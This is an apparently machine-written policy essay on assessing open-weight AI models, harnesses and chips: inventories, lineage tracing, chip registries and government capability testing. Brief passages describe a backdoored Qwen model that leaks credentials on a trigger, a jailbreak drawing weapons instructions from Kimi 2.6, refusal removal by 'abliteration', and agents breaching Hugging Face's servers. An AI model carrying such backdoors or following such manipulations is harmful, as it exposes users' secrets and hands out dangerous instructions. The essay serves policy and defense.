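# Who should assess what publicly available AI models and hardware can do, and how such assessments could be made credible

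## What is publicly available, and why someone would need to assess it

Assessing publicly available AI means finding out what people can do with AI models, software and computing hardware that anyone can obtain. Before a launch, an AI company tests one product in the form it plans to sell. But someone who downloads a model can alter it, connect it to other people's software and run it for as long as they can afford to, and the company that trained it may never know. No institution has an established responsibility for working out what such a person could achieve.

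### The parts a stranger can obtain

An AI model is, in practical terms, a large file of numbers called weights. The developer's computers adjust these billions of values during training, and they hold what the model has learned. Whoever has the file can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published the file, so anyone can download, run and alter it. A hosted model stays on its owner's computers. People use it over the internet, and the owner can monitor what they do with it and cut them off. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. Some companies control every dealing a customer has with the helper, while others let the customer take it home.

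Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones. The developer of a fully open-source model releases the source code and training data along with the weights, whereas most open-weight developers keep their training data and code secret. A person who downloads an open-weight model can therefore study what it does as closely as they like and still not know what data and code were used to train it.

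Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones now come from China. People who don't own suitable chips can rent them or pay someone else to run the model. Any company with servers may offer an open-weight model to its customers, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft and smaller specialists among those that do.

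A model on its own only turns an input into an output. A harness is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. With a coding harness, for example, a model can read files, run commands and try again after an error. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. It usually costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, and it can add abilities or remove the model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Datasets for fine-tuning and papers that explain the methods are easy to find online.

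One recent case combined nearly all of these parts. The security company ProjectDiscovery took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. The researchers then ran the altered model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, and when the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes the researchers' view that almost nothing a company runs today would detect this.

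### Why nobody can take a release back

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated the same day, announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer. It did so because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department later reversed its decision. By then, according to a July article in Lawfare, the episode had damaged trust among users abroad, and the American contractor Palantir was advising customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

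A government can order a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model, but the copies people have already downloaded will still work. An August 2026 opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues for a ban on models that fail a safety review. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world within minutes and that an American ban would bind only legitimate American users. The article likens his objection to the slogan that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. That is a fair reply to the claim that a ban would be useless, but it doesn't offer a way to recover the copies.

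The developer's safeguards are hardly more durable. A hosted model has been trained to refuse some requests, and the owner's staff and software also watch for misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned the accounts. A downloaded model lacks that monitoring. Its trained refusals are part of the weights, which anyone can change. In a joint paper reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections while its performance on tasks stays intact. Hobbyists call the procedure that makes a model stop refusing "abliteration". A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 results. This count of search results doesn't show how well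 the altered models work, but it suggests that people who want to misuse a model seldom have to alter one themselves.

An assessor who tests an open-weight model as its developer published it, with its refusals intact, may not learn much about what a determined person could get from it. Users can sometimes fine-tune hosted models to remove safety features too, as the Tech Policy Press article observes. However, the owner of a hosted model can notice this and close the user's account.

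The freedom that makes misuse hard to stop also has good uses. When agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading hosted models misclassified the forensic work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News also reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights and arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The two sides disagree about what attackers and defenders can do with the released parts, and someone would have to assess that to settle the disagreement.

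### Who is in a position to test

An outsider needs the owner's consent to test a closed model thoroughly. Anyone can open an account and type questions, but the owner's filters stay on, and the owner can read the questions and close the account. Only the owner can provide a version without safeguards or allow an outsider to fine-tune the model freely. A university laboratory, a foreign ministry, an insurer or a private individual can download an open-weight model and test it without these restrictions.

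The tester does not need the developer's cooperation after the test either. In September 2026 Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent a week testing Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Mindgard's researcher interfered with the model's standing instructions and led it to respond as if it were inside a safe test environment. It then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents. Mindgard published its findings after, by its own account, alerting Moonshot and hearing nothing back.

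Tests for AI models are also becoming freely available. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing risks in AI models, which it developed with Microsoft and other partners. The tools are on the public code-sharing site GitHub, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built their list of risks into a public ranking of open-weight and proprietary models.

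Money, skill, a mandate and trust, then, are scarce. The largest models need expensive chips, and a serious test means running them many times. Removing safeguards and building a good harness requires people whom AI companies also want to hire. Without a mandate, no assessor has to examine a given model, and no official has to read the result. Trust may be the hardest to obtain. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips on which many of these models run, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site from which people download them. Even if NVIDIA's tests were excellent, a sceptic would still want someone else to check them.

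### Before release and after it

An assessment's uses depend on whether it is done before or after a model's release. Before release, a bad result can lead the developer to withhold the weights, offer the model only as a hosted service, or train it differently. Afterward, the same result can't undo the release, but it can inform the decision about the next model. It can also warn people and help them prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software or tightening controls on the sale of dangerous materials.

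The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, made this central to its advice in 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* says that once a capability has appeared in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove it fully from circulation, so restrictions work best before then. But while an assessment could still change the outcome, the developer holds the weights, and outsiders need its consent, or a law, to see them. By the time everyone has access, the main decision has been made. To address this, the Manhattan Institute proposes that American laboratories get permission under antitrust law to cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each only after it had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give no incentive to a developer in another country that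 doesn't need anything from American antitrust law.

Testing closed models partly solves this problem, because they usually reach a given level of performance before open-weight models do. A test of today's best closed model therefore gives an early look at what open-weight models will be able to do later. NTIA called the interval between the two the "policymaking runway". In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated this interval at four to seven months for hacking skills, a figure Hedlin cites. That is enough time to prepare for some things, but legislation usually takes longer.

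### How the question took shape, 2018 to 2024

Researchers had asked who should do this work well before many AI models were available to download. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al.) set out how criminals, states and others might use AI over the following five years. Its 26 authors came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, and it grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Its appendix of open questions bears more closely on assessment than its recommendations, which drew most of the attention.

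One entry there concerns hardware. Inspectors already monitor fissile material and chemical plants to enforce weapons treaties, and the authors wondered whether anyone could monitor computing hardware in the same way. They knew of no major continuing public effort to survey it, and suspected that companies and states kept the best information secret. They thought a public or semi-public database might show who was likely to have the means for attack and defence. They were unsure whether to count video game consoles, which made up a large share of the world's computing power but did little AI work, and whether publishing the totals would push countries into a wasteful race to own the most.

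In another entry, Brundage and colleagues asked which government departments, companies or other institutions should ideally hold which responsibilities, and whether existing bodies would be enough or new ones were needed. They gave no answer. They also described a scale of openness that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through an outline of the program, to full source code with trained models and tutorials. They observed that the skill needed to reproduce the achievement falls at each step, and asked whether anyone could generalize about the skill and computing power needed to turn what a researcher has shared into a working capability. Eight years later, that question is still a good statement of what an assessor of open-weight models has to estimate.

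Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should do this assessment. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, one of the 2018 authors, had moved to Anthropic. They wrote that officials learned about AI by convening experts from time to time, which was too slow, and could instead collect figures as they do for inflation or road traffic. They distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement to show changes.

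Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test deployed systems for bias, robustness and potential for dual use. Governments would also track research through publication counts, benchmark results and the computing power, data and money going into it. They would judge how mature the technology was in fields that mattered to policy, including systems that attack or defend software on their own. The precedent was work by the US standards institute NIST, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and published some 1,200 pages of analysis on how their accuracy varied between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives, keep the core data and contract out much of the rest. They proposed small pilot projects to reduce the risk that a measurement office would produce figures no policymaker needed.

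The proposal would also limit governments to examining commercially available systems, with no more access than an ordinary customer gets. This gives up very little for open-weight models, because ordinary customers get the weights, though it looked like a concession to industry in 2021. The proposal is weaker for present purposes because its worked examples mostly test a finished system on a fixed dataset, and leave out people who take the system apart and build something else.

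The two authors predicted that if governments did nothing, the private sector would fund measurement schemes that suited its own narrow interests. Several governments have since set up testing institutes, so that condition has not quite held. Model Risk Bench roughly resembles the prediction, though its origin alone does not show that its risk definitions are slanted. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, again calls on them to track capabilities. It describes threat modelling as being at an early stage and says benchmarks often miss the capabilities that matter.

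In its 2024 report on open-weight models, NTIA concluded that the evidence justified neither restricting them at that time nor promising never to do so. It therefore recommended that officials routinely collect evidence about open and closed models, evaluate it against thresholds fixed for each risk, and act when an indicator crossed its threshold. NTIA admitted that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond to them. It also cautioned against sorting models by size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, fewer than the "tens of billions" in the official US definition of a model that needed watching, yet it beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

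NTIA's *Appendix* gives a worked example of this routine for the risk that a model helps more people to build a weapon. Experts first test leading open and closed models to see who could build the weapon with their help, whether only someone with a specialised doctorate, someone with a master's degree, a hobbyist or the average adult. Then they ask where that person would get the materials, on a scale from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. A grid matches each pair of answers to a choice of responses. If the builder needs a doctorate and the supplier is heavily regulated, the government does nothing. If the average adult could build the weapon, the grid suggests restricting models even where the supplier is heavily regulated. If the builder needs a doctorate but could buy the materials at a local shop, it suggests controls on the materials or on the fine-tuning of closed models.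 NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists. The grid is useful because it includes ways for the government to act on things other than the model. But the first question is hard to answer, because the result depends on how the testers altered the model, what software they gave it and how hard they tried.

### Dividing the job

"Collect evidence" therefore covers three kinds of work that call for different people. The first is listing the models, altered copies, harnesses and chips that are available. This is more than clerical work because, as Microsoft and NVIDIA insist, a test shows how a file behaves but cannot establish which file it is. The second is measuring what a single model can do. The third is estimating the most that a person with a given budget and skill could achieve by altering and combining the parts. An ordinary benchmark score for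 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, would not have indicated what ProjectDiscovery made from it.

Someone then has to judge whether the result is dangerous, and against what baseline, since people could already do a good deal of harm without the model. Someone also has to report the findings credibly to readers who may have reason to distrust the source. NVIDIA profits when people run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with them. Even if either company published a sound assessment, many of the people who most needed to act on it would discount it.

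## Keeping an inventory of released models, software and chips

An assessor has to know what exists before choosing what to test. Model and software files are public, but there are millions of them and their labels are unreliable. A handful of companies make the most powerful chips, but the chips' owners seldom publish how many they have or what they do with them.

### Where models and software turn up

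The obvious place to start is Hugging Face, whose *Models* page listed 3,192,960 entries in late October 2026, including image generators, speech systems and translation tools as well as chatbots. According to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*, the number of public model repositories (online folders that normally hold one model each) rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August. That is roughly 2,500 new repositories a day.

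Copying the catalogue is easy. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models through the site's public programming interface, a thousand at a time. The records took up about 500 megabytes, or some 10 gigabytes with the model cards, the pages on which uploaders describe their models. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, retrieves listings through the same interface, according to its methodological note *Hugging Face*. Copying the models themselves takes far more storage, since the weights of a single leading open-weight model take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*.

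Hugging Face doesn't host every released model. Alibaba also distributes models through its own platform, ModelScope, as TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports, and companies can share models privately. Hugging Face also removes some models, including a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which it took down for breaking its content policy, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late*. The same article reports that bloggers are urging people to keep copies of their favourite models at home. An inventory has to keep entries for removed models, because an assessor who only mirrored the site would lose track of a model just when someone had found a reason to remove it.

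Software is harder to list. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Stanford count of more than 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. That figure doesn't show how many are harnesses, or how many work. Hugging Face has started to record which coding harnesses contact its site, and their shares of the traffic vary widely from month to month. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, accounted for 67.8% of this traffic in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's mid-year report. Nearly a quarter of the July traffic came from harnesses the dataset did not yet name. An assessor who listed the important harnesses in spring would have had to redo the list by summer.

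Research papers and forums fill some of the gaps. A paper may describe a new way to compress a model or remove its refusals before anyone has packaged the method as a program. Forum posts show which combinations of model, software and chip people run and what problems they have with them. The inventory should list methods as well as files, because someone can apply a good method to thousands of models already listed.

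### Copies of copies

Many of the models on Hugging Face are modified versions of other models there. Besides fine-tuning a model, people quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. They also publish adapters, which are small files of changes that a user loads on top of the original, and merge models by combining their weights. Laufer and his colleagues mapped these family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 descendants over five generations when they took their snapshot. Of the eighteen made directly from it, five were fine-tuned and the rest were quantized.

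People use these descendants a great deal. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models whose makers had continued the original training on more data, and 4% to quantized models. A further 7% went to models that had been altered at least twice.

Counts of descendants differ widely, even for the most popular family. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for its Qwen models (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted 151,448 at about the same time. In a report that spring, Hugging Face (2026) had counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. The counts may therefore differ partly because they define a descendant differently, although Alibaba has not published a count that outsiders could check. According to Hugging Face's mid-year report,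 which Constellation Research quotes, users added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

The original developer can't supply the list either. The AI Wire reports that Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of the site's 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on ordinary computers.

The October listing shows how quickly modified versions of a model appear. The Chinese company DeepSeek had last updated its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 eleven days before the listing. Someone else's version, labelled "uncensored", was last updated just one day after DeepSeek's. A third party's compressed version showed 1.38 million downloads, about twelve times as many as DeepSeek's original. An assessor who tested only the original would have missed a version that was downloaded far more often.

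Uploaders supply these labels themselves, and the labels are often incomplete or wrong. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models which found that 96% had at least one important descriptive field missing or wrong. It also cites a study of 159,000 models, of which 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a licence. Hugging Face has no single field that marks a model as quantized, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit", excluding "unquantized". Laufer's family trees also depend on tags, so a model looks like an original if its uploader leaves out the tag that names its parent. Only 67% of the models in Laufer's study had a card, and the cards tended to get shorter and more formulaic from parent to offspring.

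### Tracing a model to its parent

An assessor can detect a renamed copy of a file by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. Identical files produce identical hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so this method can't link an altered model to its source.

Heritage inference can sometimes show whether one model was derived from another, without the uploader's cooperation or an honest label. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning tends to change the parent's weights only slightly, and a statistical test can detect the remaining resemblance. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), such a test takes little compute for two given models.

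Resemblance alone doesn't show which of two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) proposes a method for working out which models in a family descend from which. Its evaluation covers 16 language-model families, with 160 descendants in total and no base model larger than 8 billion parameters. The largest open-weight models of 2026 have up to 2.78 trillion parameters, so the method may not work as well on them.

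All these tests are hard to run at scale. Casper and his colleagues estimate that charting a platform the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Comparing each of the 2,500 repositories that arrive in a day with just 400 possible parents would take a million comparisons, not counting those needed for the models already there. Checking the parentage of a few hundred important models is much more realistic.

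The test may miss some descendants. Researchers have mostly worked on models with one parent, but a merged model has several. A developer can also train a new model to imitate an old one's answers (distillation), and the new model may then have much of the old one's ability without sharing any of its weights. An uploader can also alter a model's weights to conceal its origin.

Developers could make a model easier to trace by adding a watermark before release, a hidden pattern in the weights or behaviour that identifies the model. They could also provide a proof of training, a cryptographic record showing that they trained the model in the way they claimed. Neither is ready for general use. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current watermarks undetectable, and they say that proofs for large training runs need far too much computing. They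 also found no mention of provenance techniques in the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, though they caution that a developer may use a technique without mentioning it.

Tracing a model's ancestry is useful for deciding which earlier test results might apply to it and which files to examine after something has gone wrong, but it can't certify that the model is safe. ProjectDiscovery's altered model was descended from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a perfect ancestry test would have confirmed this without revealing the backdoor.

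### Choosing what to test

Casper and his colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, partly because tests that involve fine-tuning are expensive. Fortunately, most models in the catalogue are rarely used. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of the models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

Starting with the most downloaded models would be a mistake, though, because downloads are concentrated among small and often old models. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. One small model that converts text into numbers for search engines had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Models with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads ever made from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. Hugging Face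 acknowledges that automated systems inflate the figures for small models by repeatedly fetching the same file.

Comparing each model with others of similar size and age would be fairer. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models through Hugging Face data, partly does this by expressing downloads as multiples of a baseline. But even an adjusted count measures popularity, and a criminal needs only one download to misuse a model. Popularity is more useful for estimating how many people a hidden flaw could affect.

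New base models, those that a developer has trained from scratch, should be tested first. Models derived from them get most of their abilities from the base model, so carefully testing one base model can provide some information about hundreds of files. Base models are also few enough to track. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) identified fifteen notable releases in the 29 days to 14 July, when Hugging Face probably gained some 70,000 repositories. The fifteen ranged from 556 million to 952 billion parameters and included several kinds of model, so a single set of tests wouldn't have suited them all.

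A sudden jump in reported performance is another reason to examine a model. A fine-tuned model may score far above its parent, for example, or a small model may match one ten times its size. Some repositories contain machine-readable test results, so an assessor could search for such jumps automatically. Uploaders report these scores themselves, and a high score may only mean that the model was trained on the answers, so the assessor would still need to run its own test.

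An assessor should also include some popular altered versions, particularly those advertised as no longer refusing requests, and a small random sample of everything else. Most models in the random sample will be dull or broken, but without it the assessor cannot estimate how often the selection rules miss something important.

### What public traces can reveal about use

An inventory shows what people can obtain, but finding out what they do with it is much harder. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, studied how far open-source intelligence, the systematic analysis of public information, could detect AI systems operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists and rated twelve kinds of trace by how easily an outsider could collect them and how much they would reveal. Their question is narrower, but an assessor monitoring how people use released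 models would rely on many of the same traces.

The interviewees rated public code repositories, purchasing records and databases of AI incidents as easy to monitor but only moderately informative. Unexpected connections between systems, or a system copying itself across the internet, would be more informative, but outsiders could rarely observe them without a regulator's powers. The interviewees had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the cloud companies that run models for others. Leading models need so much hardware that a few of these companies do most of the work of running them.

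That vantage point is of little help when a model runs on someone's own computer, because it need not contact a provider. Bollinger and colleagues found that outsiders see less as users move from the cloud to their own machines. They conclude that public information can complement private records, such as AI companies' logs, but can't replace them. They acknowledge that their framework hasn't been tested on a real case, because none has been confirmed.

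An assessor needs the released models, software and chips to estimate what a person could do with them, but doesn't need to know who has been using them. Estimating how much harm people are actually doing requires evidence of use, and much of that evidence will never be public for open-weight models.

### Measuring what a chip can do

A count of chips is only useful if one also knows what each chip can do, how many each owner has, and what the owners use them for. The evidence for each of these comes from a different source, although people often treat them as a single question when they talk about "computing power".

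Manufacturers advertise a chip's peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, provides a better figure. In the training tests, companies measure how long their systems take to train a specified model to a specified quality. In the inference tests, they measure how fast their systems run a finished model while meeting a required accuracy and, in some versions, a limit on delay. Entrants in the "closed" division must all use an equivalent model, so the results reflect the hardware and how well engineers have tuned it. The "open" division allows more changes.

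Participants in MLPerf submit their code and records along with their results, and other participants can examine them before MLCommons publishes anything. Because many of them compete for the same customers, they have a motive to look for mistakes. But companies choose what to enter, so a chip's absence may mean that it performs badly, that its maker is secretive or that nobody bothered to submit it. An ordinary buyer may also get less out of the same equipment, since specialists prepare the entries. MLPerf measures only speed, not how much a given amount of computing adds to what a model can accomplish.

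### Counting chips and finding their owners

The TOP500, the best-known list of large computers, has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations. It was not designed to count AI hardware. The test uses 64-bit numbers, while AI programs mostly use shorter, less precise ones, so a machine built for AI may rank lower than its usefulness for AI would suggest.

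The greater problem is that owners have to run the test and submit the result. To do so, a private company would have to interrupt profitable work and reveal the size of its machine to rivals. Most operators of large AI clusters (groups of chips wired together to work as one machine) don't take part. This mattered less when governments and universities owned most of the largest machines. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing performance in their dataset of AI clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

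That dataset came out of work with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tries to count clusters without relying on their owners to report them. Its researchers combine company announcements, news reports and other public records. Satellite images, building permits and electricity supplies can also help, because a large cluster needs a lot of power and cooling. For example, a site that draws 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips if each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts. An error of a fifth in either number would change the estimate by roughly a fifth, and the site may hold fewer chips than it could power.

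Pilz and his co-authors found about 500 clusters and estimated that these held 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing performance in that category. The dataset captures many of the largest systems, but the missing 80 to 90% probably differs from the rest, since owners who want publicity are easier to find. *The Closing Window* cites the paper and later Epoch data for its claim that relatively few large data centres contain the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. That may well be right, given how AI companies build, but a dataset with this coverage could not establish it alone.

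If manufacturers reported how many chips of each type they had sold, an assessor could compare those totals with the chips found in known clusters and see how many were unaccounted for. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so only a few companies would need to report. However, their reports would not show where resellers had sent the chips.

An international chip registry would go further by recording who holds each chip and when it changes hands. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses such a registry as one of the options for giving governments a clearer view of AI. The paper, whose 19 authors include several from OpenAI, argues that chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or models because large clusters are hard to hide, a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, computing power is easy to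 quantify, and few companies control the supply. It presents the registry as an illustration and says that its authors disagree about which of the options would be desirable.

A registry would work best for chips that have not yet been sold. *The Closing Window* argues that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already in circulation, especially smuggled ones, which may not appear in any formal record. Each year without a registry therefore adds to the number of chips that would be hard to find later.

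### Finding out what the chips are doing

Even a perfect registry would not answer the third question, because a cloud company may own a chip that a hundred customers use in a week. Sastry et al. therefore also consider requiring cloud providers and AI developers to report how much computing they use for training. A more ambitious option is workload monitoring, in which a technical system checks what kind of work a chip is doing, ideally without exposing the customer's data. For example, it might distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model.

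Such systems are immature, and a determined owner might deceive them. *The Closing Window* notes that if states distrust the monitoring, they might have to demand full access to each other's workloads, or even inspect switched-off chips. Those measures are for a treaty between rivals, and an assessor who only wants to know roughly who could train a powerful model needs much less access.

An inventory of chips is more useful for learning who can train models than who can use them. *The Closing Window* puts the number of chips needed to train a leading model at 10,000 to 100,000, but a few chips can run the finished model. A list of large clusters can therefore help an assessor work out who might release the next powerful open-weight model, but it is almost no help in working out who could misuse the most recent one.

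### Objections to counting chips

Companies object that their chip holdings are commercial secrets. A competitor who knew how many chips a developer had could guess when its next model would appear. Sastry and colleagues accept that leaks of strategic and commercial information are a real risk. A government could reduce this risk by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing only totals by country or type of owner. The public would then have to trust that the totals were accurate, and foreign governments might not. This drawback seems acceptable for sales totals, which reveal little about any one buyer, but it is harder to justify for detailed records of what each customer runs.

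*The Closing Window* points out that military data centres may contain many AI chips and that governments may refuse to include them in an inventory. Rival states could then never be sure that the count was complete, which could make a treaty limiting AI development unworkable. The omission hardly matters for an assessment of what members of the public can do, because they can't use military chips.

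The privacy objection is strongest against monitoring workloads. A record of what people run on rented chips could expose medical research, legal work or political activity, and a government could abuse it. Sastry et al. recommend developing monitoring methods that protect privacy and exempting small-scale computing. The exemption protects most individuals but leaves a gap, because millions of people own gaming computers that can run smaller open-weight models, and no practical registry would include those computers.

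The gap is likely to widen. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is too wide to be of much use for planning, but even at the low end, a task that needs 81 chips today would need only one in four years. The paper warns that governing AI through hardware would probably fail if one consumer chip became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

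Registering every gaming computer would be intrusive and probably futile. It would be simpler for an assessor to assume that anyone who wants a good consumer chip can buy one, and then test what people can do with it. Inventories of individual owners are worthwhile only for quantities of hardware that few people can afford.

### Chip tracking in law

Policymakers have taken up parts of these proposals, mostly for other purposes. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters to the US government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so American officials lost a source of information they had barely begun to use.

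Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required a developer to notify the European Commission when it uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. The notice covers only that model, not how many chips the developer owns or what else it uses them for.

The American Chip Security Act comes closer to a registry. The version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have the Commerce Department require location verification for export-controlled AI chips, and exporters would have to report chips that had been diverted. The bill was meant to stop smuggling to China and other rivals. It would help locate powerful chips abroad, but it would not count those that American companies bought and kept at home, and no one could tell from a chip's location which model it was running.

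## Measuring what one released model can do

After choosing a model from the inventory, an assessor must find out what it can do in the form its developer published. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, has described two such tests in enough detail for readers to follow them from the download to the conclusions. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). It also tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and finished that assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release (CAISI, 2026).

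### From the download to a working model

CAISI downloaded both models from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers under its own control, so it knew which files its results belonged to. Paying Z.ai or a hosting company to run them would have been easier, but a host can add filters, serve a compressed version or read the test questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests through such services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

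Even with the right file, the assessor has decisions to make. GLM-5.2 comes in a version with 16 bits per weight and a compressed one with 8. CAISI tested the compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that one to customers. It also used the developer's recommended settings, including how much text the model can take in at once, how random its word choices are and how long it reasons before answering. For the mathematics tests, CAISI added a short prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. The five models in the report's main comparison all scored between 95% and 100% on those tests, so the prompt made more difference than the choice between leading models.

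A mistake in the set-up can make a good model look mediocre, and the low score alone would not reveal the mistake. CAISI therefore tried to reproduce results that the developer had published. For both models, it matched the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For GLM-5.2, it also reproduced a result on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest, partly to check that compression had not done much damage. The check works even if the model saw the questions in training, since the aim is only to get the same score from the same file. It is less reassuring about long tasks with tools, because neither test requires tools.

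CAISI ran the American hosted models with their external filters switched off, so that it could measure the most they could do. It left the refusals that developers had trained into the models, and it did not test "abliterated" copies. A model that refused a hacking task would therefore have scored as if it were unable to do it. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2, which refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. (An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.)

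### Choosing the tests and limiting the effort

An assessor who picks benchmarks after seeing the scores can make almost any model look good or bad. CAISI says that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance. The suite for DeepSeek V4 Pro had nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI classed two of the nine as held-out tests. It wrote one of them, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language. Hidden test cases check whether the new version behaves like the old one. The ARC Prize Foundation supplied the other, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from its benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The foundation calls this set "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles.

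An evaluator can more easily keep a test secret when the model is open-weight. CAISI can run PortBench on DeepSeek's model without the questions leaving its own servers. It reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the questions pass through someone else's computers. Unless the companies agree not to keep the questions, each use makes the test a little less secret.

These are the scores that CAISI published for DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American hosted models, in per cent except for the last row:

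| Benchmark | Field | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | Held-out | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
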